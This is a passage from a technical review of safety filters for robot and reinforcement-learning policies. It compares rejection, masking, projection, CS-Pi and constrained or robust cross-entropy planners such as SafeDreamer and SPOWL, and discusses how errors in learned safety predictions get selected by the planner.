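When every proposed action is rejected, the most lenient fallback is to execute one anyway. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in DILLO, a filter for robot arms. The policy proposes five action chunks, or short sequences of movements. A small language model receives each chunk along with the policy's internal representation of the scene, then describes the likely outcome and gives a positive or negative verdict. The robot executes a chunk with a positive verdict if there is one. If all five verdicts are negative, it executes one of the chunks anyway so that it never stalls.

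This filter reduces the number of bad actions but can't rule them out, and it gives less protection the more often the policy proposes them. If each chunk has an 80% chance of passing, the robot executes a rejected one 0.03% of the time, but if the chance is 20%, that rises to 33%.

DILLO's verdicts cover progress on the task as well as danger, so Pappa and colleagues measured success rather than violations. The larger version raised the success rate on a simulated football task from 65% to 80%, but that is a difference of only three episodes out of 20. On a suite of 90 varied tasks, it lowered the success rate from 71.4% to 70.5%. In a separate analysis of 900 episodes from that suite, moderate filtering raised success by 1.7 percentage points, while stricter filtering lowered it by 4.4 because it rejected too many good actions. The filter added 0.26 to 0.38 seconds to each decision, compared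 with about 0.01 seconds for the policy alone.

### Masking, replacement and projection

A system can also deal with unsafe actions without redrawing them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the methods into three types:

- Masking restricts the policy's choice to safe actions from the start.
- Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller.
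- Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.

With a finite list of actions, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest. This produces exactly the same distribution as rejection sampling and avoids repeated draws, but it requires testing every action on the list. That is impossible with continuous actions, such as steering angles, so Krasowski and colleagues instead shrink the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range.

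Suppose steering commands run from −1 to 1, and only those between −0.5 and 0.5 are safe. The table shows what each method does with an unsafe command of 0.9 and a safe one of 0.4.

| Method | Command of 0.9 | Command of 0.4 | Effect on the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Redraw from the policy | 0.4 | Safe commands keep their relative odds |
| Random replacement | Any safe command, all equally likely | 0.4 | All safe commands gain equally |
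| Projection | 0.5 | 0.4 | Commands pile up at the edges of the safe range |
| Continuous masking | 0.45 | 0.2 | The whole distribution shrinks |

Random replacement weakens the policy's preferences among safe actions. If the delivery robot replaced every choice of A with B or C at random, it would take B on 55% of trips and C on 45%, instead of about 67% and 33%. Continuous masking changes even commands that were already safe. The version that Krasowski and colleagues tested also requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range.

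Their benchmark uses a strict test that never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one action that would also pass. This avoids the problem of the sliding car, because the system never enters a state where no safe action is available. The test requires a model that covers everything relevant to safety in the real system, including the worst possible disturbances.

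Krasowski and colleagues trained five standard learning algorithms with each type of filter, using ten random seeds per algorithm. The two tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone moving in a vertical plane. The filtered agents committed no violations, while the unfiltered ones still did after training had converged. On the drone task, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened less often. Penalising each intervention improved training further.

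Projection placed actions at the edge of the safe set, which often left few safe actions for the next step. Small numerical errors could also make the search for the nearest safe action fail, so projection needed its own fallback. Krasowski and colleagues don't recommend projection unless a suitable controller already exists. They recommend masking for finite lists of actions and replacement for continuous actions.

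This ranking may not hold for larger systems or for policies that have already been trained. The pendulum has two state variables and the drone has six. The benchmark tests actions by converting the safe set into a list of linear inequalities, which takes too much computation for systems with many more variables. The agents also trained with the filters in place, so they could adapt to having their actions replaced. A policy that has finished training can't adapt, and a random safe action may stop it from completing its task.

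### Constraints that appear after training

Many recent robot policies learn from human demonstrations and then have to obey constraints that the demonstrations didn't include. For example, an arm that has learned to open a drawer may have to avoid a wine glass nearby. The policy wasn't trained to avoid the glass, so its acceptance rate may be very low.

Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2026), in *SAD-Flower*, tested rejection in this situation. They generated batches of trajectories and discarded any that broke constraints absent from training. In a large maze with new obstacles and a limit of 0.1 on the size of actions, the plans still entered forbidden areas by an average of 0.16 and exceeded the action limit by 0.11. These violations presumably came from batches in which every plan failed, since a sampler that executed only passing plans would have had none. The paper's own method, which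 corrects each plan while generating it, had no violations of either kind and earned slightly more reward (1.69 compared with 1.52).

*CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) compares rejection with several alternatives on flow-matching policies. These policies start from random noise and remove it in small steps until an action chunk remains. Demonstrations often show several ways of doing a task, so a policy may produce distinct groups of actions, called modes, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

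The simplest test was a two-dimensional navigation task with obstacles that the policy had never encountered. A rollout counted as a safe success if the agent reached the goal without a collision. The unfiltered policy had a safe success rate of 5.2%. Rejection raised the rate to 79.4% but needed an average of 73,921 calls to the policy's network per rollout. Projection reached 99.8% with 52 calls.

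However, projection produced actions that the policy would almost never choose. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the average log-likelihood of the actions under the policy was 1.66 with rejection, the same as with no filter, and −85.89 with projection. A few extreme actions can dominate such an average, and the difference was smaller by a less sensitive measure. Under rejection, 75% of paths stayed entirely within the region that the demonstrations covered, compared with 64% under projection. Likelihood matters because the policy has no other record of what the task requires, so a projected movement may clear the wine glass but miss the drawer handle.

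### Why gradient guidance can aim between two safe routes

Gradient guidance, a soft method, is the usual way to constrain this kind of policy without retraining it. At each noise-removal step, it nudges the unfinished action in the direction that most reduces a penalty, such as one that grows as the arm gets closer to an obstacle.

The penalty only makes sense for a finished action, so during generation guidance uses the policy's current estimate of that action, which is an average over everything the noisy action could still become. Suppose an obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5, and the policy may pass it at −1 or at 1 with equal probability. Both routes are safe, so no correction is necessary. But guidance calculates a correction at their average, 0, which is in the middle of the obstacle. The quickest way out may be backwards, towards neither route. A series of such corrections can leave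 the action between the routes, and a finite penalty doesn't guarantee that it will clear the obstacle.

Guidance should use the average slope of the penalty over the possible finished actions, but it uses the slope at the average action. The two are equal if the penalty is quadratic. Otherwise, the error tends to grow with the spread of the possible actions and with how sharply the penalty's slope changes. A steeper penalty approximates a hard constraint more closely but makes this error worse.

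The navigation results fit this explanation. Guidance achieved safe success in at least 98% of rollouts in three scenarios where one safe corridor dominated. In two scenarios where the only safe route was a narrow passage that the policy rarely used, it achieved safe success in 15% and 7% of rollouts.

Robot arms have the same problem with joint angles, because an arm can often reach the same point in several ways. Bhattacharya and colleagues give an example of two arm positions that place the hand within 0.02 millimetres of the same point, but averaging their joint angles places the hand 31 centimetres away from it.

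### Draw, project, add noise, redraw

CS-Pi combines projection with redrawing in a loop. It uses projection to locate the safe actions, then has the policy generate a new action nearby.

1. Draw an action chunk from the policy.
2. Find the nearest safe chunk and measure the distance δ to it.
3. If δ is close to zero, the drawn chunk is safe, so execute it.
4. Otherwise, mix the projected chunk with random noise. The projected chunk gets a weight of n = k/(k + δ) and the noise gets 1 − n, where k is a setting that the designer chooses.
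5. Run the policy's noise removal from that point to produce a new chunk, and return to step 2.
6. If the loop reaches its limit on repetitions, project the last chunk and execute the result.

The distance δ determines how much of the original action is kept. With k = 10, a chunk 10 units from safety gets equal weights of projection and noise, so the policy may switch to a different mode. A chunk only 0.1 units away gets a 99% weight on its projection and changes little. The loop starts from almost pure noise each time if k is close to zero, which is rejection sampling, and adds almost no noise if k is very large, which gives a result close to plain projection.

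Each redraw is more likely to pick actions near the projected one, so CS-Pi doesn't preserve the relative odds of safe actions exactly. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured the difference on a small problem in which an obstacle blocked one of two equally likely modes. Of 241 draws that landed in the blocked mode, exact rejection moved 92.5% to the open mode, CS-Pi moved 85.9%, and projection moved none. CS-Pi saves computing time over rejection only when safe actions are rare. About half of all draws in this problem were safe, so the two methods needed almost the same number of network calls.

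In the main simulated test, a robot arm with seven joints had to move a small cube from a shelf to a table without hitting new obstacles. The results table shows the results for 150 of these tasks and for two-dimensional navigation. SafeDiffuser is an earlier method that corrects the action at each noise-removal step.

| Method | Navigation: safe success | Navigation: network calls | Shelf: safe success | Shelf: collisions | Shelf: network calls |
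|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.2% | 456 | 3.3% | 80.0% | 240 |
| Gradient guidance | 67.2% | 298 | 32.0% | 0.7% | 240 |
| Rejection | 79.4% | 73,921 | 34.7% | 38.7% | 8,745 |
| Projection | 99.8% | 52 | 55.3% | 6.0% | 240 |
| SafeDiffuser | 100.0% | 92 | 13.3% | 19.3% | 240 |
| CS-Pi | 99.0% | 283 | 81.3% | 3.3% | 271 |

On the shelf task, the arm collided in 38.7% of rollouts even though rejection sampling could draw up to 100 chunks per decision. Often, none of the chunks drawn were safe. Guidance and projection led to few collisions, but they often pushed the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles. With projection, the arm reached the cube and completed the movement in 58.7% of rollouts, compared with 84.7% with CS-Pi.

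Most of CS-Pi's lead over projection comes from the loop, not the final projection in step 6. Without that step, its safe success on the shelf task was still 74.0%. The main result of 81.3% may be slightly high by chance, since four repeat evaluations with the same k averaged 75.8%. In navigation, SafeDiffuser matched CS-Pi with a third of the network calls, so CS-Pi's extra calls aren't always necessary.

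The number of network calls also understates the computing time, because it leaves out the search for the nearest safe chunk. On the shelf task, a rollout took 76 seconds with CS-Pi, 49 seconds with projection and less than 5 seconds with no filter.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also tried CS-Pi on a real robot arm that had to put an apple on a plate without touching nearby objects. A camera system located the objects once, at the start of each trial. CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, projection in 8, gradient guidance in 5 and the unfiltered policy in 2. The three-trial difference between CS-Pi and projection is weak evidence that CS-Pi is better. The researchers didn't test rejection on the real arm.

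In logs from the real arm, the policy's first draw was safe for 73.9% of chunks, and the loop found a safe redraw for another 21.2%. For the remaining 4.8%, the arm executed the final projection. Half of these projected movements still overlapped the estimated obstacles by about a centimetre or more, because the search for the nearest safe chunk was approximate.

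## Rejecting unsafe plans

An action can look harmless but lead to trouble a few steps later, as when a robot speeds up towards a distant wall. A planner already predicts what would follow each action, so it can detect such problems and reject whole plans. It samples many action sequences, removes those whose predicted cost is too high, and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward from the rest.

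### The cross-entropy method

Random shooting is the simplest way to plan by sampling. The planner draws thousands of random action sequences, predicts the reward of each, and executes the first action of the best one. Most of the draws are wasted. For a robot that takes two motor commands per step, an eight-step plan consists of 16 numbers, and few random draws get most of them right.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses each batch of plans to decide where to sample the next one:

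1. Give every number in the plan its own normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation.
2. Draw a batch of plans and predict the total reward of each.
3. Keep the few plans with the highest rewards, called the elites.
4. Replace each mean and standard deviation with those of the elites.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the elites are nearly identical. Then execute the first action of the best plan.

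The planner in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) draws 500 plans per round, keeps 12 elite plans and stops after about eight rounds, so it evaluates up to about 4,000 plans before each action.

CEM needs only a score for each plan, so the predictions can come from any simulator or neural network. Some planners, such as those based on successive convex programming, also need the score's derivative with respect to each action.

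Because each normal distribution has a single peak, CEM can aim between two safe routes, as gradient guidance does. With the same obstacle from −0.5 to 0.5 and elites split evenly between −1 and 1, 38% of the next batch would hit the obstacle. Later rounds may settle on one side by chance, but until then the planner wastes many samples.

### Adding a constraint

In *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wen and Topcu (2018) changed how CEM chooses its elites. If enough samples satisfy the constraint to fill the elite places, constrained CEM takes those with the highest rewards. Otherwise it takes the samples with the lowest costs, whatever their rewards. The search therefore moves towards the feasible region first and improves reward once it gets there.

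In the original method, each sample was a complete set of policy parameters, and the algorithm estimated that set's average reward and cost by running trial episodes. Later planners applied the same rule to action sequences and used a model to predict rewards and costs. Some earlier motion planners had discarded every trajectory that broke a constraint. When a whole batch fails, discarding every trajectory gives no indication of where to search next, because a near miss is treated the same as a head-on collision.

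Wen and Topcu tested constrained CEM on a simulated robot that navigated with only local sensors. They used four combinations of objective and constraint, and repeated each experiment five times. One constraint required the robot to visit a goal region in at least half of its episodes. Constrained CEM found feasible policies in all the experiments, even when it started from an infeasible one. CPO either needed many more episodes to find a feasible policy or converged to an infeasible one. When CPO started from a feasible policy, it quickly left the feasible region. Constrained CEM also left it early, but soon returned.

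In one experiment, Wen and Topcu also trained TRPO with a fixed penalty weight of 100. Its policies either broke the constraint or stayed far inside it, and constrained CEM got a higher reward than any feasible policy from TRPO or CPO. However, the policies were small networks with two layers of 30 units. Wen and Topcu expect their method to need more samples than gradient-based methods in high-dimensional problems, because it gives no information about policies it hasn't tried. The method is better suited to planning in this respect, since a short plan has only a few dozen numbers.

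### When too few plans are safe

A batch may contain some safe plans but too few to fill the elite places, so the planner needs a rule for choosing the rest. Suppose a robot is deciding how far to the side of an obstacle to pass. An offset of at least 1 metre is safe, but a smaller offset gives a shorter path and more reward. The planner has four elite places and draws seven plans, with offsets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 metres. Only the last two are safe.

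| Rule | Elites | New mean | New standard deviation | Safe plans in the next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit to the safe plans alone | 1.1, 1.4 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 95% |
| Fill up with the lowest-cost plans | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 59% |
| Rank unsafe plans below safe ones, by reward | 0.1, 0.3, 1.1, 1.4 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 31% |

Liu and colleagues refit the sampling distribution to the safe plans alone, which makes the next batch safer but narrows the search. If a batch contains just one safe plan, the standard deviation drops to zero and every later draw copies that plan. The planner then executes it, even if it earns little reward.

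Wen and Topcu's rule fills the places with the lowest-cost plans. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule but inflates the predicted costs where its model is uncertain. Filling the places this way keeps the search broad but also keeps the planner sampling on both sides of the safety boundary.

Even when a planner ranks every unsafe plan below every safe one, the order of the unsafe plans matters. If the planner orders them by cost, it picks the same elites as it would by filling up. If it orders them by reward, it picks the most dangerous plans in this example, because they take the shortest path. Subtracting the same large penalty from every unsafe plan has this effect, because it leaves them ordered by reward.

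If no plan in the batch is safe, the planner still has to execute an action, so it can only look for the least bad plan. Rejecting plans therefore doesn't guarantee safety, even when every prediction is correct.

### Why long plans rarely pass

A plan passes only if all its steps are safe, so long plans are much more likely to be rejected. Suppose each step is independently safe with probability 0.9, and the planner draws 500 plans. On average, about 174 will pass if each plan has 10 steps, but only about 3 will pass if each has 50.

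| Steps in the plan | Share of plans that are safe | Expected safe plans out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 174 |
| 30 | 4.2% | 21 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.6 |

The planner has 12 elite places to fill. It has plenty of safe plans to choose from at 10 steps and a few more than it needs at 30. At 50 steps, it would need about 2,300 draws to expect 12 safe plans, and a batch of 500 has an 8% chance of containing none.

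Redrawing one step at a time would require far fewer steps to be drawn. Each step would take 1.1 draws on average, so a safe 50-step plan would take about 56, whereas drawing whole plans takes 194 attempts on average, or 9,700 steps. However, a planner that works this way can reach a state with no safe next step, and it can't compare the total rewards of complete plans.

The assumption of independent steps is also pessimistic. In a real task, dangerous steps tend to cluster, so a plan that keeps away from an obstacle at one step will probably be safe at the next. CEM also moves its distribution towards safe plans after each round, so later batches should contain more of them. Even so, the calculation shows why planners keep their horizons short, although this means they detect dangers later.

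### Robust CEM against penalised CEM

Liu and colleagues compared rejection and penalties in Safety Gym. An ensemble of four or five neural networks learned to predict the robot's next state, and a separate classifier learned to predict whether that state was unsafe. All the planners planned eight steps ahead.

Robust CEM rejects every plan with a predicted violation. It averages the predicted reward over the ensemble but uses the highest predicted cost, so it rejects a plan if even one network predicts that the robot will enter a hazard. The two baselines instead subtract a large penalty for each predicted violation. One plans with CEM and the other with random shooting, which draws 5,000 plans and uses no elites.

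The table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 steps of training, averaged over three random seeds.

| Task | Robust CEM | Penalised CEM | Penalised random shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Penalised CEM had 3 to 15 times as many violations as robust CEM. The researchers describe robust CEM's reward as slightly lower than the other methods', but they show this only in learning curves, without giving numbers.

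They argue that reward and penalty conflict when a planner adds them together. In a workshop version of the paper, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) add that driving straight at the goal earns the most reward, so the penalised planners trade safety for reward. In CEM, this could happen if high-reward but unsafe plans entered the elite set and pulled the mean towards the hazards.

That explanation holds only if the penalty is too small or safe plans are scarce. With a discount factor of 0.98, even a violation at the end of an eight-step plan lowers the plan's score by at least 0.85λ. If λ is more than about 1.2 times the largest possible difference in reward between two plans, every safe plan outranks every unsafe one. Unsafe plans can then become elites only when fewer than 12 of the 500 plans (2.4%) are safe. Otherwise, given the same predictions, penalised CEM picks the same elites as robust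 CEM.

The results for random shooting also count against the explanation. Random shooting never refits a mean, so unsafe elites can't affect its sampling, yet it committed about as many violations as penalised CEM. With a large enough penalty, it would execute a plan with a predicted violation only if all 5,000 plans had one. Many of its violations may therefore come from wrong predictions. Robust CEM guards against these by using the worst case, whereas the penalised planners maximise an expected score.

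The planners also discount costs differently. Robust CEM multiplies the cost of a violation by 0.4 for each step into the future, whereas penalised CEM multiplies it by 0.98. This changes which plan is chosen when none are safe, but doesn't affect which plans are safe. Suppose one plan has a violation only on the first step, and another has a violation on each of the other seven. With a factor of 0.4, their costs are 1 and 0.67, so robust CEM chooses the second plan. With a factor of 0.98, the costs are 1 and 6.5, so penalised CEM chooses the first. Robust CEM will always postpone the first violation, which gives the robot time to find a better plan, whereas penalised CEM may accept an immediate violation.

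The researchers also tested the three planners on Point Goal 1 with the same learned models and random seed. Robust CEM again had the lowest cost, with a reward comparable to the others. On one difficult layout its reward dropped, while the costs of the penalised planners jumped. This test rules out differences in the learned models as the cause, but not differences in how the planners estimate cost. The study is good evidence for robust CEM as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from rejection.

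Planning with a learned model also took far fewer steps in the environment. On Point Goal 1, the planners converged after about 5,000 steps, while TRPO, which learns without a model, took 4 million. Liu and colleagues call this an 80-fold reduction, but these figures give an 800-fold reduction. Even if the planners took the 10,000 steps covered by the violation counts, the reduction would be 400-fold. Part of it may come from easier inputs, because the researchers replaced the simulated distance sensors with the relative positions of objects to help the model learn.

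### What a limit on every plan costs

A planner that applies the limit to each plan separately can't use a random mixture of plans. In the three-route example, it picks B on every trip and earns 0.5 less than the best mixture of A and B.

The robot could recover that 0.5 by carrying over its unused budget. Each trip on B leaves 0.1 unused, and each trip on A exceeds the limit by 0.3, so three trips on B offset one on A. However, this makes sense only if the safety requirement applies to the average over trips.

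The loss is much larger if no safe plan reaches the goal. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) set up a navigation task in which the lane from the start to the goal passes through a forbidden area. The robot has to enter the area or leave the lane to reach the goal, but it can satisfy both constraints by never moving.

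They compared constrained CEM and penalised CEM with their own method, TierCEM, which removes the plans that break the most important constraint, then those that break the next one, and so on. If a constraint would remove every remaining plan, TierCEM instead selects the plans that break it least. It can also treat progress towards the goal as the most important constraint, as it does in the results below. They ran each planner 20 times.

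| Planner | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that entered the forbidden area | Runs that left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained CEM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalised CEM, weight 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Penalised CEM, weight 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| TierCEM, forbidden area before lane | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| TierCEM, lane before forbidden area | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With constrained CEM, the agent stood still in every run. This is the right behaviour if both constraints are hard, but if one could be relaxed, the planner has no information about which one.

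At every penalty weight tested from 0.05 to 2, the robot entered the forbidden area in all 20 runs, and at a weight of 5 it usually failed to reach the goal. Penalised CEM did as well as TierCEM only when the two constraints had separate weights, 0.5 for the more important one and 0.02 for the other. TierCEM needs the constraints' order of importance rather than their weights, but it has other settings to tune. With a slightly narrower initial sampling distribution, the robot using TierCEM reached the goal in only two of five runs with one ordering and in none with the other.

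A planner that relaxes constraints too easily can break them even when it doesn't need to. In a second task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target and could do so without breaking either constraint. With 1,200 plans per round, constrained CEM left the block 21 pixels from the target on average and broke each constraint on less than 0.5% of steps. TierCEM got the block equally close, but when the lane constraint came last in its order, the robot was outside the lane on 65% of steps.

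When the researchers moved the target farther away, constrained CEM's error rose to 88 pixels, while TierCEM's rose to only 31. In another test, the planners used a learned model and only 300 plans per round. Constrained CEM again kept violations rare, but it left the block 105 pixels from the target, compared with 58 for TierCEM. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues attribute this to the smaller batches, in which few plans were both safe and useful.

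### SafeDreamer: planning in a learned world

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applies constrained CEM to robots that see only through a camera. It learns a world model that compresses each image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The model also predicts rewards and costs, so the planner can evaluate a plan without generating images.

At each step, SafeDreamer draws some plans from CEM's normal distribution and others from a policy trained only for reward. The policy's plans speed up the search and keep it from becoming too cautious. SafeDreamer then takes each plan's average cost per step, scales it up to a full episode, and compares the result with the budget. If enough plans are within the budget, it ranks those by reward. Otherwise, it ranks the whole batch by cost.

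Scaling up the cost makes the test strict. In an episode of 1,000 steps, one certain violation in a 15-step plan scales up to 67, far above a typical budget of 25. With that budget, one certain violation is enough to reject any plan shorter than 40 steps. A budget that would allow violations on 2.5% of an episode's steps therefore nearly bans them within each plan, although a plan can still pass if the predicted risk is small at every step.

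The system has three versions:

- **OSRP** plans as described above.
- **OSRP-Lag** also subtracts a penalty from the reward of each safe plan. A cost critic estimates costs beyond the end of the plan, and a PID controller adjusts the penalty weight.
- **BSRP-Lag** doesn't plan while the robot is acting. It uses the world model to generate imagined experience and trains a policy on it with a Lagrangian method.

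OSRP-Lag combines a rejection test with a penalty. The test rejects plans with high predicted costs in the near future, and the penalty discourages plans that pass the test but lead towards danger later.

On five camera-based navigation tasks, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with a 94.3% lower safety cost. LAMBDA is an earlier method that also combines a world model with a Lagrangian penalty. This is the study's most striking result, but it comes from the only version that doesn't reject plans.

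Online planning helped in only some tasks. OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag on a task with moving obstacles, possibly because it could replan as they moved. In a pushing task, the robot did best by wedging its head into a gap in the box. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, but the online planning versions struggled to find the strategy. Huang and colleagues suggest that these versions' plans were too short and too few. On a more crowded task, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP because of its cost critic.

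The researchers also ran constrained CEM with the true simulator in place of a learned model. It still struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles, which they attribute to the short horizon and the lack of a cost critic. Without a critic, the planner can't account for dangers beyond the end of its plan, even if its predictions up to that point are perfect.

### SPOWL: comparing plans with a policy

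A fixed cost limit is hard to choose when the planner is still learning. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) tested constrained CEM with several limits and two ways of estimating a plan's cost.

One estimate of a plan's cost included a cost critic's prediction of the costs after the plan ended. With this estimate, low limits delayed learning because the untrained policy was unsafe and the critic initially predicted high costs. Performance improved only once the critic's predictions fell below the limit. Higher limits allowed learning but led to many more violations.

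The other estimate counted only costs within the three-step plan. The robot learned faster with it, but the planner often detected violations too late. A limit of 1 would still allow roughly one violation every three steps, or about 70 in a 200-step episode. Much smaller limits kept the robot safe but greatly reduced its reward.

Their own method, SPOWL, replaces the fixed limit with a comparison to plans drawn from a cautious policy. It trains this policy with a Lagrangian method and uses the world model to predict the results of the policy's plans. A candidate plan passes if its predicted reward is at least the average for the policy's plans and its predicted cost is no higher than their average. If no candidate passes, the policy's own plans become the elites.

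SPOWL then compares the planned action with the policy's action. It executes the planned action only if its critics rate it at least as rewarding and at least as safe, and otherwise executes the policy's action. In the tests, more than 60% of the actions came from plans. Planning worked best where the robot's movements were easy to predict, while the policy learned faster on the four-legged Doggo.

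Because the test is relative, it doesn't enforce an absolute limit. If the policy's plans have an average predicted cost of 10, a plan with a predicted cost of 9 can pass. SPOWL therefore relies on the Lagrangian training to make the policy safe, and uses planning to improve on that policy.

The table shows the reward and cost per episode after 5 million training steps. SPOWL builds on the planner TD-MPC2, which ignores costs. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost budget of 25.

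| Task | TD-MPC2 | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 27.5, 52.3 | 26.9, 1.5 | 12.0, 10.3 | 14.5, 19.7 | 19.2, 31.0 |
| Point Goal 2 | 27.4, 179.0 | 13.7, 4.8 | 5.2, 0 | 2.0, 33.7 | 3.2, 26.1 |
| Point Push 1 | 20.8, 34.2 | 18.7, 1.8 | 12.5, 7.3 | 4.4, 24.2 | 2.4, 25.5 |
| Point Button 1 | 33.4, 103.3 | 10.0, 5.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 3.7, 33.6 | 1.3, 22.8 |
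| Car Goal 1 | 34.8, 51.2 | 31.3, 1.0 | 6.6, 0 | 18.4, 30.5 | 21.6, 25.6 |
| Doggo Goal 1 | 27.9, 72.6 | 19.0, 0.3 | 1.1, 0 | 0, 21.8 | 0, 0 |
| Ant Goal 1 | 61.0, 70.9 | 38.9, 2.0 | 0.2, 0 | 5.1, 23.6 | 0, 0 |

SPOWL earned more reward than every other safe method in the table on all seven tasks, and its average cost never exceeded 5.4. It gave up little reward on the easier tasks. On Point Goal 1, for example, it had 97% fewer violations than TD-MPC2 and earned only 2% less reward. On Point Button 1, which has moving obstacles, it earned 70% less reward than TD-MPC2.

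The comparison is less fair to the other methods. All of them received distance-sensor readings, but Huang and colleagues had tested SafeDreamer mainly with cameras. SafeDreamer couldn't start collecting data on the Ant task because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and the Ant's episodes can end earlier. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO usually need more than 5 million steps, and the original Safety Gym experiments trained Doggo for 100 million.

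SPOWL's low final costs also exclude violations during training. On Point Goal 1, its cost averaged 0.0133 per step over the whole of training, or about 66,500 violations in total. On Point Goal 2, the total was about 140,000, compared with about 110,000 for SafeDreamer.

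## When the safety prediction is wrong

Robust CEM, SafeDreamer and SPOWL all judge plans by a learned model's predictions. A planner can enforce a hard constraint by rejecting every plan with a predicted cost above the limit and still cause violations, because the constraint applies to predicted cost, not real cost. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path, and the planner may choose it.

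If the model overestimates a plan's cost, the planner can reject a safe plan and lose some reward. If it underestimates the cost, an unsafe plan can pass. Underestimates do more harm than their frequency suggests, because the planner chooses among the passing plans by predicted reward, not at random.

### How choosing the best plan favours misjudged ones

Suppose 60% of the plans in each batch are unsafe. The learned test passes every safe plan, but it also passes 2% of the unsafe ones (its false-pass rate). In a batch of 500, all 200 safe plans pass, along with about 6 of the 300 unsafe ones. About 3% of the passing plans are unsafe, so a random choice among them would usually be safe.

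The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and unsafe plans often score higher because they take the shortest path. In the worst case, every unsafe plan scores higher than every safe one, so the planner chooses an unsafe plan whenever at least one passes the safety check.

| Plans in the batch | Unsafe plans that pass, on average | Chance that the planner chooses an unsafe plan |
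|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 500 | 6 | 99.8% |

Searching more plans makes the chosen plan more likely to be unsafe, even though the test is equally accurate in all three rows. For that risk to fall to 1% with 500 plans, the test could pass only about one in 30,000 unsafe plans.

The table applies when the test's errors are independent across plans. In practice, if the model misses an obstacle in one plan, it will probably miss it in every plan that passes nearby. If all the errors in a batch coincided, the planner would choose an unsafe plan in 2% of its decisions, whatever the batch size. Real tests fall between these extremes. CEM increases the risk, since unsafe plans that pass the test and have high rewards become elites, and the next batch contains more plans like them. The risk is lower with replanning because the robot executes only the first action of each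 plan, and the danger may show up in a later prediction in time to avoid it.

The general effect is the optimizer's curse, which *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, credits to Smith and Winkler (2006). It occurs even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose 500 plans all have a true cost of 5, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 2 on average. With 10 plans, it would be about 3.5. According to *Search or Scoring?* (2026), when a planner minimises predicted cost and the errors are large, a bigger search mainly lowers the predicted cost, not the true cost. The overrated plans are typically ones the training data doesn't cover, according to *SAFER*.

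*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measured the effect with scorers trained on preference labels. These scorers estimate reward, not safety cost, but the planner selects for their errors in the same way. Searching harder reduced the true return on every task except one, but with a perfect scorer it maintained or improved the return on every task except one.

Standard accuracy checks did not show how well a scorer would judge the planner's own proposals. One scorer was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores for the proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Another had a correlation of 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals. A false-pass rate measured on a random test set may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate among the plans that a planner finds.

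### Taking the worst of several predictions

Robust CEM guards against underestimated costs by rejecting a plan if any network in its ensemble predicts a violation. If each of five networks independently missed 2% of unsafe plans, all five would miss only about three in a billion. The rule also rejects more safe plans. If each network wrongly rejected 5% of them, the five together could reject 23%.

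A softer version averages the most pessimistic predictions instead of taking the single worst. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses this average to combine an ensemble of safety critics for a four-legged robot.

Networks that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit is much smaller than calculated. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's predictions were wrong there, but the networks still agreed. The existing safety filters they tested, including one that relied on disagreement between the networks, reacted too little, and the car collided.

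After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter compares the state it predicted with the state it infers from the new observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then judges the proposed action by the least safe state within that radius. If errors exceed the radius too often, the radius grows, up to a cap. In the slippery region, the filter intervened early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, but this doesn't directly limit collisions, because the function that rates each state's safety is also learned.

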